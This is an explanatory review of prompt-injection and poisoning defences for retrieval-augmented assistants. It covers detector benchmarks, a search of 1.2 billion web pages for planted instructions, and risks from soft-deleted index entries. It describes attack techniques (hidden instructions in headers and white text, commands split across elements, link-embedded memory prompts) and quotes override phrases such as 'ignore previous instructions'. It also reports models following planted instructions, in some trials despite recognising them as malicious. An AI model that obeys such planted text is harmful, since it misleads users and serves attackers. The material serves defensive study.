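The DenialRAG experiments used an attacker who didn't know the defence, so a better-informed attacker might succeed more often. Dekel and colleagues tested two adaptive attackers. One read the honest passages before writing the false one, and the other revised the false passage after seeing the system's answer. Both attackers still succeeded less often against sparse attention than against ordinary attention, and accuracy was higher with sparse attention.

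A survey of 118 papers by Liu and colleagues suggests that tests of this kind are far from routine. Only 48 of the papers earned the survey's best rating for testing against attackers who adapt, and only 11 let an attacker make several queries and adjust each one after seeing the previous reply. The second figure is less relevant to poisoning than to data theft, because a poisoning attacker can adapt by rewriting the planted document without querying the system.

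Papers on poisoning defences seem to do somewhat better. Of the 47 papers in the group covering poisoning, planted instructions and tracing answers to their sources, 51% earned the best rating. The attacks in these papers can defeat defences that look strong in ordinary tests. In one example from the survey, a PoisonedRAG attacker who knew the system's internals made a document detector miss up to about 96% of poisoned documents.

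Of the 118 papers, 108 reported that their defence improved protection. Liu and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that the problem is nearly solved, because researchers almost always tested their own defences against attacks they had implemented themselves. Only one paper earned the best rating for independent evaluation. Seventy-two papers gave single figures without confidence intervals, repeated runs or significance tests, which raised serious concerns about statistical uncertainty.

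## AlignSentinel: telling hostile instructions from harmless ones

The handbook that sets the meal limit also tells employees to submit receipts within 30 days, book through the travel portal and ask a manager before spending more. Recipes, manuals and policies are full of such instructions, and people search them to find out what to do. A planted page may also contain instructions, but these are meant for the AI assistant. Both kinds can have the same grammar, so a detector has to tell them apart by the intended reader and the requested action.

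Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AlignSentinel* that most detectors treat any text containing an instruction as an attack, whether the instruction is hostile or harmless. Their example is a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker, which may return advice such as "use active voice for clarity". This is an instruction, but it is also the kind of help the user wanted. A detector that flags every instruction would block this advice, and in a company assistant it would block much of the handbook.

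### Three classes instead of two

AlignSentinel compares each text with the instruction that sets the task. In RAG, that is the user's question, and the text to check is a retrieved passage. Jia and colleagues tested the closest equivalent, the responses that an AI agent receives from tools such as web search. AlignSentinel sorts them into three classes:

- A misaligned instruction tries to override the task.
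- An aligned instruction is consistent with the task.
- A non-instruction text neither reinforces nor contradicts the task.

In one example from AlignSentinel, a user asks for Nike discount coupons on Amazon. A response that lists two offers contains no instruction. If it also suggests trying them at checkout, it contains an aligned instruction. A response that tells the assistant to recommend goods for a resale scam contains a misaligned instruction.

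The table applies these definitions to three passages that the assistant might retrieve when an employee asks about the meal limit.

| Passage | Detector that flags every instruction | AlignSentinel's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| "Submit receipts within 30 days." | Flag | Pass |
| An order telling any AI assistant to give 400 euros as the limit | Flag | Flag |
| "The meal limit is 400 euros." | Pass | Pass |

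The receipts passage could count as aligned or as non-instruction, because it gives employees an order that has little to do with the question. The choice doesn't matter, since both classes pass. Most of AlignSentinel's mistakes in the tests came from confusing these two classes.

The false limit passes because it contains no order.

The planted order is a harder case than it looks because it specifies how to answer the employee's own question, rather than changing the subject or adding a task. A classifier trained mostly on orders that lead away from the task might misclassify it as an aligned instruction. Jia and colleagues don't report results for orders of this kind.

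### What the classifier reads

AlignSentinel uses the language model's attention weights rather than examining the wording directly. These weights measure how much each token draws on each earlier token, and the model computes a separate set for each attention head in each layer. Jia and colleagues found that tokens in misaligned texts put less weight on the user's request than tokens in the other two classes do.

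For each pair of a passage token i and a question token j, AlignSentinel collects the attention weights from all L layers and H heads in a vector z_ij. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the vector has 1,024 entries. A passage of 100 tokens and a question of 12 tokens produce 1,200 vectors.

Passages vary in length, so the system has to reduce these vectors to one of fixed size. The simpler version, Avg-first, averages them and passes the result to a small neural network f:

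z̄ = (1 / (|x| · |s|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ z_ij  and  ŷ = softmax(f(z̄))

Here |x| is the number of tokens in the passage and |s| is the number in the question. The softmax function turns the network's three scores into probabilities for the three classes.

The other version, Enc-first, transforms each vector with a small network g before averaging:

h̄ = (1 / (|x| · |s|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ g(z_ij)  and  ŷ = softmax(W h̄ + b)

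where W and b are learned numbers. Averaging first can hide a local irregularity. Suppose that one head's weights for four token pairs are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in one passage, and 0.3 for all four in another. Both average 0.3, so Avg-first receives the same number for each. If g subtracts 0.5 and replaces negative results with 0, the averages become 0.1 and 0, and the passages differ.

Training adjusts only these small networks. The examples carry one of the three labels, and the language model itself stays as it is.

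Like sparse attention, AlignSentinel generally can't be used with models reached through a commercial service. It also needs the question to come before the passage in the prompt, because a token can draw only on earlier text, but many RAG systems put the question last, as did Dekel and colleagues' sparse-attention tests. AlignSentinel can't screen documents as they enter the index either, because there is no question yet to compare them with.

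### Eight domains and five baselines

Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to create a benchmark covering eight domains, which are coding, entertainment, language, messaging, shopping, social media, teaching and the web. Each domain has ten simulated agents with different functions, and each agent has about 400 tool responses, of which 200 contain a misaligned instruction, 100 contain an aligned one and 100 contain none. The training examples came from eight agents per domain and the test examples came from the other two.

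The next table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the eight domains, with Qwen3-8B as the language model. A false alarm is a harmless response that the detector flags, whether or not the response contains an instruction.

| Detector | Basis for the decision | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Meta's small classifier, trained on known attacks | 0% | 70–100% |
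| DataSentinel | Whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | 0–48% | 0–31% |
| Attention Tracker | Whether attention moves away from the user's request | 1–15% | 1–49% |
| Activation classifier | How the text changes the model's internal state | 1–37% | 10–39% |
| DeBERTa classifier | A small language model trained on the benchmark | 0–3% | 0–17% |
| AlignSentinel, Avg-first | Attention weights | 0–1% | 0–1% |
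| AlignSentinel, Enc-first | Attention weights | 0% | 0–1% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Jia and colleagues report slightly higher averages for the same model (1% false alarms and 2% missed attacks for Enc-first) and don't explain the difference.

Half of the harmless test responses contain an aligned instruction, so a detector that flagged every instruction and nothing else would have a false alarm rate of 50%. DataSentinel's rate was close to that in entertainment (48%) and language (46%), but at most 6% in the other six domains. Prompt Guard 2 missed most of the attacks. The criticism that detectors flag every instruction therefore applies to some detectors in some domains.

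The DeBERTa classifier made almost no errors in four domains, which raises a question about the benchmark. The classifier was trained on the same examples as AlignSentinel but apparently read only the tool response, so it couldn't check whether an instruction suited the user's request. The wording alone must often have revealed which instructions were misaligned, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote them separately from the harmless responses.

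Tests on other researchers' data are better evidence. Jia and colleagues trained AlignSentinel on their own benchmark and ran it on IHEval, a test set with both aligned and conflicting instructions. On tool responses, Enc-first made almost no errors with any of three language models. On 100 examples from OpenPromptInjection, it raised false alarms on 0% to 6% of the harmless texts and missed at most 5% of the attacks. But that set contains hardly any aligned instructions, and none of these collections resembles a company handbook, where nearly every sentence may be an instruction.

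### Suspicious words

The simplest detector searches for words and phrases common in attacks. It is fast and easy to understand, but the same words also occur in ordinary text. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure how often this overlap causes false alarms.

They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless requests, then calculated the difference for each word w:

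Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

R_b is the word's rank in the harmless collection, and R_m is its rank among the attacks. If "ignore" ranked 2,000th in harmless text and 50th in attacks, the difference would be 1,950, making it a strong candidate. A language model and three human raters reduced the candidates to 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless texts, of which 113 contained one trigger word, 113 contained two and 113 contained three. Li and Liu checked the texts by hand.

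A filter that flagged any of the 113 words would flag all 339 texts, because each text was built to contain at least one of them. Several small trained classifiers did no better, even though they can take the rest of the sentence into account. ProtectAI's classifier flagged a question about whether a programmer could ignore a warning, and it gave most of the weight to the word "ignore".

The table shows how detectors performed in 2024.

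| Detector | NotInject texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99% | 97% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43% | 49% |
| Lakera Guard | 12% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 79% |
| InjecGuard | 13% | 77% |

Detectors need to be judged on both the attacks they catch and the false alarms they raise. The first Prompt Guard caught nearly every attack, but only by flagging nearly everything that contained a suspicious word. Llama Guard 3, which Meta designed to detect harmful content in general, raised almost no false alarms but missed most of the attacks.

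InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own classifier. After training it once, they tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. This reduced its false alarms on NotInject from 36% to 13%. InjecGuard took about 15 milliseconds per text, while GPT-4o took almost eight seconds.

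### Evidence that detectors learn surface cues

In January 2026, Li, Yu and colleagues repeated part of this test on five detectors in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. They used only the 113 NotInject texts with three trigger words, and compared the results with those for about 4,000 ordinary harmless texts. They then removed the trigger words and ran the detectors again.

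| Detector | Ordinary texts flagged | Texts with three trigger words | Same texts without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues call this causal evidence that the decisions depend on words rather than intent. The evidence is strong for ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2, because most of their false alarms disappeared once the words were gone. It is much weaker for Lakera Guard and Deepset, which still flagged most of the texts they had flagged before, so something else about those texts must have triggered them.

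Lakera Guard's result is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 figures. Its 12% rate on 339 texts means 42 false alarms. Even if all 42 had been among the 113 texts with three trigger words, the rate for that group would have been 37%, well below 58.5%. Lakera may have changed its service between the two tests, or the teams may have used different settings.

Prompt Guard 2 raised far fewer false alarms than the first version, but it missed at least 70% of the attacks in every domain of the AlignSentinel benchmark. Its training focused on known attacks, and many of the benchmark's misaligned instructions contain no explicit override phrase.

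Some developers train the answering model itself to resist planted instructions, but this can also teach it to rely on surface cues. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A version of Llama 3 trained with a method called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while the original model refused at most 4% of either. Attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, so the model had probably learned to distrust whatever comes last.

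Newer safety models do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that its own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the 339 texts. IBM's Granite flagged 1.8% of the texts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Like Llama Guard 3's low rate, these figures don't show how many planted instructions the models would catch.

### AgentWatcher's written rules

A trained classifier gives a label but no reason. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to apply written rules, so an operator can read the reasoning and change the rules.

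AgentWatcher runs after the main model has produced an answer or chosen an action, but before the result takes effect. It uses attention weights to find the parts of the retrieved text that most influenced the result. It selects three windows of ten tokens with high average attention, and keeps the 150 tokens before each and the 50 after it. The second model, called the monitor, therefore reads at most 630 tokens of retrieved text, however long the documents are. It also reads the user's task, the main model's response and the rules. It replies with a short explanation and a decision, and quotes any planted instruction it finds.

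The ten basic rules cover, among other things, text that takes control away from the user's task, requests work beyond it, or sends the user to an outside website. For agents that use tools, Wang and colleagues added exceptions for instructions the task requires and for content from a source the user named. An operator would probably need more exceptions for a handbook, since a line directing employees to the travel insurer's website could break the rule about outside websites.

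On HotpotQA questions with long documents, two types of attack succeeded 13% and 34% of the time without a defence, and AgentWatcher reduced both rates to 0%. Accuracy without an attack fell only from 58% to 57%. DataSentinel also stopped nearly all the attacks, but its false alarms reduced accuracy on the clean questions to 14%.

Each AgentWatcher check took 8.2 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. Wang and colleagues suggest running it only before risky actions, such as sending money or executing commands. That doesn't help an assistant that only answers questions, because none of its answers stands out as a risky action.

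Written rules don't settle every case either. In one test, the user wanted to buy a pencil set, and the agent came across a harmless email from Alice, who asked for a replacement light bulb and gave her account password to pay for it. The monitor flagged the email because it requested an unrelated purchase with another person's login. A human who didn't know Alice might have flagged it too. Wang and colleagues conclude that some cases require information about how trustworthy the source is, which can't be determined from the text.

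### Failed and successful attacks look different inside the model

A planted instruction does harm only if the model follows it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, October 2026) tested whether detectors based on a model's internal signals distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Of 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, 800 succeeded on Qwen3.6-35B and 569 on Gemma-4-26B.

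They then compared the detectors' scores for each group with those for 1,000 harmless prompts. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table shows the two methods with the clearest contrast. Attention Tracker, one of the AlignSentinel baselines, measures attention to the user's request, while PIShield is trained on examples to recognise prompts that contain planted instructions.

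| Model | Method | All attacks | Failed attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.691 | 0.949 |
| Qwen | PIShield | 0.793 | 0.898 | 0.637 |
| Gemma | Attention Tracker | 0.707 | 0.636 | 0.887 |
| Gemma | PIShield | 0.935 | 0.980 | 0.821 |

On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker have nearly the same overall score, but PIShield is good at finding attacks that fail and Attention Tracker is good at finding attacks that work. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant order is easy for the model to recognise and therefore to refuse, while a subtler order leaves a weaker trace of recognition but draws more of the model's attention as it prepares its answer. On both models, the same two of the other three methods are better at finding successful attacks, and the third is better at finding failed ones.

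An operator would normally care more about the successful attacks, so a high overall score can be misleading. Gupta and Tembey caution that they tested only two models and one prompt format, adapted some of the methods to fit that format, and replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions. They add that differences in wording or length could explain part of the pattern.

They didn't test AlignSentinel, and its behaviour is hard to predict from these results. It uses attention weights, as Attention Tracker does, but it learns from labels for whether an instruction is present, as PIShield does.

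Adaptive attackers have defeated many published detectors, and Wang and colleagues consider it highly challenging to build a defence that withstands strong ones.

### What to do with a flagged passage

How much a detector's error rates matter depends on what the system does after a flag. There seem to be no published comparisons of the main options, so the argument for each is based on what it removes and what harm a false alarm would do.

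Dropping the passage is the simplest option. The model answers from the other retrieved passages, and a false alarm affects only one answer, though that answer could be badly wrong. The detector might drop the handbook passage because it is full of orders, but keep the planted page because it contains only the false limit. The model would then tell the employee that the limit is 400 euros, since the only evidence against that figure is gone.

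Removing only the offending sentence keeps the rest of the passage. AgentWatcher's monitor already quotes the text it flags, and Wang and colleagues list several tools that locate planted instructions and cut them out. AlignSentinel would need such a tool because it gives one label for the whole text. Removal suits a legitimate page to which somebody has added an instruction, such as a forum thread with one hostile comment, much better than a page the attacker wrote. If the planted page contains both an instruction and the false limit, removing the instruction leaves "The meal limit is 400 euros" in the prompt with nothing suspicious beside it.

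Quarantining the document keeps all of its passages out of every answer until someone has reviewed it. This protects later employees as well as the current one, but it makes each false alarm more disruptive. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages and its errors are independent. A handbook of 100 harmless passages then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one false alarm, which would be enough to remove the whole handbook. An operator could require several flags before quarantining a document, but a document with only one planted instruction could then escape quarantine.

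Asking a person brings in knowledge the detector lacks, such as who Alice is. Wang and colleagues suggest stopping the agent and warning the user. That makes sense when the agent is about to spend the user's money, but an employee asking about the meal limit can't be expected to judge a wiki page. The wiki's administrator can judge the page by checking who wrote it and when. But reviews take time, and planted instructions are rare enough that most flags may be false alarms.

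These options work best together. The system could leave the flagged passage out of the current answer and send the document to the administrator, who would decide whether to quarantine it. For documents that only a few trusted people can edit, such as the official handbook, the system could keep using the passage during the review. An administrator who opens the planted page because it gives the assistant an order may also notice the 400 euros.

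## A search of 1.2 billion web pages for planted instructions

The share of an administrator's flags that are false alarms depends partly on how common planted instructions are. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion public web pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites or servers). They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000.

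### Collecting the pages and choosing the phrases

The pages came from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of its October 2025 edition, some 200 terabytes of uncompressed content. Common Crawl can miss servers that no other page links to, so they also used Censys and Shodan, which scan internet addresses directly. These services supplied 3,346 more records. The prevalence figure comes from Common Crawl alone because the Censys and Shodan records included only those that matched a search phrase.

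Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases. They gathered typical wordings, such as "ignore previous instructions", from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then swapped in alternatives, such as "commands" for "instructions". The Aho–Corasick algorithm finds all the phrases in a single pass, so search time grows with the length of the text but hardly at all with the number of phrases.

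The researchers considered trained classifiers and perplexity tests but judged that both would take too much computation on so many pages. The average page was about 180 kilobytes, mostly markup, so a classifier built for short texts would have had to process it in many pieces.

### Checking the matches

The phrases appeared on 20,350 Common Crawl pages. Many were tutorials, software documentation or news articles about prompt injection, the usual name for planting instructions in a model's input. Khodayari and colleagues therefore extracted the 1,000 characters around each match, grouped matches with the same wording and position, and inspected a random sample of 1,000 groups to identify common kinds of harmless match. They opened representative pages in a browser and reviewed unresolved cases individually. They counted a match if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system, but not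 if it only quoted or explained one.

They accepted every match in an HTTP header without this review. Headers are fields that a server sends before the page, and an ordinary header is unlikely to contain "ignore previous instructions".

A little under half of the matching pages passed. They contained 12,075 planted instructions, and results from Censys and Shodan brought the total to 15,387. The 9,676 Common Crawl pages belong to 285 hosts, so a few operators who put the same text on hundreds of pages strongly affect the one-in-124,000 figure. 54 wordings account for 95% of the instructions. The most common, an instruction to return random numbers, occurs 3,504 times.

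### Where the instructions were and what they were for

Site operators had placed 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl pages. Another 18% were in material that other people had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and similar user contributions.

Across all three collections, 7,887 instructions were in HTTP headers, which browsers don't display. Another 2,892 were in code comments, page metadata or data meant for search engines. The remaining 4,608 were in the body of the page. When Khodayari and colleagues opened those pages in January 2026, they found 2,703 instructions hidden from readers, for instance as white text on a white background, and only 236 visible ones. Most of the others had disappeared since October.

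For RAG, the instructions in the body matter most, because many systems index only the text they extract from a page. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, put six instructions into a fake council page about bin collections. The text extractors dropped the one in a code comment and the one in an image description. They kept the other four, three of which a human reader couldn't see. If other extractors behave the same way, only about 30% of the instructions in the web study would have reached an index.

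Most of them also had nothing to do with changing an answer. Some instructions count towards more than one aim in this table.

| Aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Keep personal data or copyrighted text from being reused | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
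| Steal data | 13 |

Promotion, about a tenth of the total, is the category closest to retrieval poisoning. In a direct attempt at source dominance, one site put the same notice on 540 pages, telling AI systems that the page was the authoritative source on its topic and that they should trust no other.

### How models responded

Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each containing a different instruction. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials.

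| Format | Model followed the instruction | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser builds it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the most dangerous format, probably because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. It is also the format RAG indexes usually store. The low rates for HTML and full responses are partly misleading, because many of those inputs were too long for the smaller models.

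The plain-text rate may itself understate how often a planted instruction affects a model that reads it. Extraction removes headers and comments, so some of the 100 instructions probably never reached the models in that format.

Models with at most 8 billion parameters followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed 0.6% across all formats and pointed out the instruction in 25% of trials. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

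These rates are far below the near-100% success in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, where researchers designed the planted document to work. Most of the planted instructions on the web are stock phrases that their writers probably never tested on a current model.

### What the phrases can't find

The count is a minimum for the pages searched. A list of explicit English phrases misses most paraphrases and instructions in other languages, and a text search can't find words inside an image. Common Crawl has little content from behind logins, and a site can show an instruction only to visitors that look like AI crawlers. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge all these gaps.

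The search method also affects some of the findings. For example, 99% of the instructions reportedly try to override the model's task, but many of the search phrases describe such overrides, so the search was bound to find them.

Microsoft (2026) found a kind of planted instruction that a search for the phrases would probably miss. In 60 days of email traffic, it identified 50 prompts from 31 companies, hidden in links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the link opens an assistant with a prompt that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The examples that Microsoft published don't tell the assistant to ignore anything, and they are in the link's address, where a scan of the visible text wouldn't find them.

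Other searches in 2026 also found mostly crude attempts, but they don't provide a comparable rate. Google also searched Common Crawl for known phrases, then had its Gemini model classify the matches and people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

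Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that 38% of the planted instructions in its monitoring data were visible to readers, compared with under 2% in the Khodayari study. It also reported that 14% were meant to destroy data, which was rare in the Khodayari study. Unit 42's categories don't mention headers, which explains part of the difference in visibility. A security company's data probably also contain more malicious sites than a general web archive does.

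ilSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* reports on a newer search by Signals Corps, which examined 217 million server responses from a 2026 edition of Common Crawl. Nearly 8,000 sites sent headers addressed to AI systems, but only some of these tried to manipulate them. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* used similar trigger phrases and describes ten verified cases.

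### Most flags are wrong when attacks are rare

Suppose, for illustration, that one passage in 10,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 95% of hostile passages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million passages then include 100 hostile ones, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, are correct.

In general, if p is the hostile share, t the share of hostile passages that the detector catches and f the share of harmless ones that it flags, then:

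correct share of flags = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The next table applies the same imaginary detector to two measured rates. The résumé rate comes from Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, which reports that a study found hidden instructions in roughly 1% of 196,682 résumés.

| Collection | Hostile share | Correct share of flags |
|---|---|---|
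| Illustration | 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% |
| Web pages (Khodayari and colleagues) | 1 in 124,000 | 0.08% |
| Résumés | about 1 in 100 | 49% |

On the 1.2 billion web pages, the detector would raise about 12 million false alarms and find about 9,200 pages with planted instructions. Reviewers would open about 1,300 flagged pages for each one that contained a planted instruction. These false alarms are a second reason, apart from the cost of running a classifier, to search for phrases instead at this scale. The phrases wrongly matched only about nine pages per million, though nobody knows how many planted instructions they missed.

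The web figure is only a rough guide for RAG. It counts pages, and one page can produce dozens of harmless passages, so the hostile share of passages should be lower. But the search also missed an unknown number of attacks. The hostile share in a company wiki could be higher or lower than on the web, and there is no comparable measurement of a wiki.

Where planted instructions are as rare as they are on the web, a detector that catches 95% of them could raise no more than one false alarm in about 130,000 pages for half of its flags to be correct. The usual tests are far too small to confirm a rate that low. A detector that flags none of NotInject's 339 harmless texts could still have a false alarm rate of almost 1%.

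A second detector can recheck what the first one flags. If both have the error rates above and make mistakes independently, about 7% of the remaining flags on web pages are correct, and the pair catches 90% of the attacks. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a tutorial on prompt injection could easily trigger false alarms in both. Unit 42's own article, for example, opens with a directive telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. The page is harmless, even though it contains attack phrases and a real instruction to AI systems.

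### Scanning at indexing or at retrieval

The size of the collection and the number of questions determine whether scanning takes less computation at indexing or at retrieval. At InjecGuard's speed of about 15 milliseconds per text, scanning all 21 million Wikipedia passages from the PoisonedRAG experiments at indexing would take three and a half days on one processor. With 1,000 questions a day and five passages retrieved for each (k = 5), scanning at retrieval would take more than 11 years to reach the same number of checks. For a company wiki of 100,000 passages, scanning at retrieval would match the number of checks done at indexing after 20 days.

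Scanning pages at indexing leaves time for a person to review the flagged ones. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the first scan of the wiki would produce about 1,000 false alarms. An administrator could review these in a few days while the flagged pages stay out of the index. At retrieval, an employee is waiting for an answer, so the system has to decide by itself. If it drops every flagged passage and the errors are independent, about 5% of questions lose at least one of their five passages to a false alarm.

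A scan can go out of date because instructions may be added to pages later. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. A planted instruction was already present on 66% of the pages with a copy from about a year earlier, and on 93% of those with a copy from three months earlier. A single scan about a year earlier would therefore have missed the instructions on about a third of the pages with a copy from that time.

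This is a problem mainly for systems that fetch live pages to answer a question. If a system answers from a stored copy, a change to the original can't affect it until it collects the page again, and the operator can scan the new copy then. The scanner must read the same copy that the index stores, because a site can send different text to different visitors. Unit 42 describes a page that assembled its hidden instructions in the browser after a delay, so a scanner that read only the first version would miss them. Operators also need to rescan old copies whenever the detector is updated to recognise another kind of attack.

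Unit 42 found web pages that split a command across several elements. Each element is harmless when a scanner reads it alone, but a model that reads the whole page can piece the command together. Splitting documents into passages could have the same effect in RAG. For example, one passage might tell AI assistants to take all expense limits from the travel annex, and another, in a planted annex, might give the meal limit as 400 euros. A scanner that reads one passage at a time during indexing would find an odd but mild instruction and a plain statement.

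Scanning at retrieval can catch the pair only if the detector checks the retrieved passages together with the question. Most detectors in published tests classify one text at a time, so an operator would have to retest them on joined passages, where a single false alarm could discard all five passages.

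## Ghost Vectors: deleted embeddings that remain in the index

After an administrator deletes the 400-euro page, the assistant usually stops retrieving it within seconds, but the page's embedding may stay in the index file much longer. Removing an embedding from the most common kind of vector index is slow and can make later searches worse, so many systems use soft deletion, which marks the embedding as deleted but leaves it in the file. In June 2026, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues extracted 500 soft-deleted embeddings from a database's files and turned some of them back into partly correct text (*Ghost Vectors*).

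### How an HNSW index works

Comparing a question with every stored embedding takes time proportional to the size of the collection. To avoid this, *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) proposed the index now known as HNSW, a graph in which each embedding is a node linked to a limited number of nearby nodes.

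The graph has several layers. The bottom layer contains every node, and each higher layer contains a random selection of the nodes below it. The system chooses a new node's highest layer with the formula

l = ⌊−ln(u) · m_L⌋

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, m_L is a setting, and the brackets mean rounding down. If m_L = 1/ln 16, each node has a one-in-16 chance of reaching the next layer up. An index of 100,000 passages would then have about 6,250 nodes in the layer above the bottom one, 390 in the next, 24 in the next and one or two at the top.

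A search starts in the top layer and moves to whichever linked node is closest to the question, until none is closer than the current one. It then repeats this from the same node in the layer below. Nodes in the upper layers are farther apart, so the search makes long moves first and shorter ones later. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best candidates it has found and returns the k closest.

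This is much faster than checking every passage, but the search can miss one if no good route leads to it. Researchers measure this with recall, the share of the true nearest neighbours that the search finds.

To add a passage, the system searches for its nearest neighbours and links it to them in both directions. If a neighbour then has too many links, the system removes some. The finished graph therefore depends slightly on the random layers and on the order in which the passages arrive.

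### Why removing a node is awkward

The planted page and the handbook passage are about the same subject, so they are probably close together in the graph, and some searches may reach the passage through the planted page. Removing the planted page's node cuts those routes and could make the passage harder to find.

The system could repair the gap by linking the neighbours to each other, but it has no complete list of the nodes that link to the planted page. *MERIT* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that these indexes store only each node's outgoing links. To find incoming links, the system has to check every node's list, or keep a second set of lists and update it with every change.

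Soft deletion avoids this work by only marking the node as deleted. The search can still pass through the node but leaves it out of the results. *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui, 2025) compared soft deletion with two alternatives on HNSW indexes of 500,000 vectors. Each round of the test deleted a batch of vectors and added the same number of new ones.

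| Method | What the system does | Time to delete 100,000 vectors | Effect on search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft deletion | Marks the nodes | About 0.0001 seconds | Lowest accuracy and speed, and memory use grows every round |
| Physical deletion | Removes the nodes and their links, without repairs | Up to about 100 seconds | Slightly less accurate than rebuilding, but fastest |
| Rebuilding | Builds a new graph from the remaining vectors | About 100 seconds or more | Highest accuracy |

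Rebuilding takes about the same time whether the batch is large or small, so the time per deletion rose about a hundredfold when Yamashita and colleagues deleted 1,000 vectors at a time instead of 100,000.

In these tests, soft deletion lost accuracy partly because the search removed passages marked as deleted only after collecting its results, so it could return fewer passages than requested. Yamashita and colleagues warn that it may eventually return none.

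This could matter after a poisoning attack. Suppose an attacker planted 20 pages about the meal limit and the administrator has soft-deleted them all. If the search still collects the ten nearest nodes before removing deleted ones, all ten could be planted pages. The employee's question would then retrieve nothing, so the attacker would no longer control the answer but would still keep the handbook out of it.

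A system can avoid this by searching until it has enough live passages, which takes longer. That may explain a result that seems to contradict the table. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) removed 80% of the points from an HNSW index and found that soft deletion gave recall 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the paper's own repair method, but much slower queries.

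### Repair, compaction and rebuilding

Simple repairs don't preserve recall through repeated deletions and insertions. Singh, Subramanya and colleagues (2021), in *FreshDiskANN*, deleted 5% of a million vectors, put the same vectors back, and repeated this 20 times. The contents were the same after each cycle, so recall should have stayed constant. It fell steadily, both when they only removed the deleted nodes' links and when they connected each node that had pointed to a deleted node to the nodes that the deleted node had pointed to.

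The graph was becoming too sparse. The usual rule drops a link from node p to node r if p already links to some node q that is closer to r. Singh and colleagues changed the rule to drop the link only if

α · d(q, r) ≤ d(p, r)

where d is the distance between two nodes and α is greater than 1. The detour through q now has to bring the search considerably closer to r, so more links survive. With this rule, recall stayed close to 95% through 50 cycles, even when they replaced half of the index each time.

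The system adds deleted nodes to a list and repairs all the affected links together once the list reaches perhaps 1% to 10% of the index, instead of repairing the graph after every deletion. This delayed clean-up is a form of compaction. For an index of nearly a billion vectors, merging changes equal to 10% of its size took about a tenth as long as rebuilding. Building a good HNSW index of 100 million vectors takes one and a half to two hours on a 48-core machine.

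In *ANNLib* (2026), marking deleted points and repairing the index was also faster than a full rebuild, even when only 10% of the points remained. *Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) reports that an index repaired after deletions was almost as good as a newly built one, while soft deletion made the index much worse.

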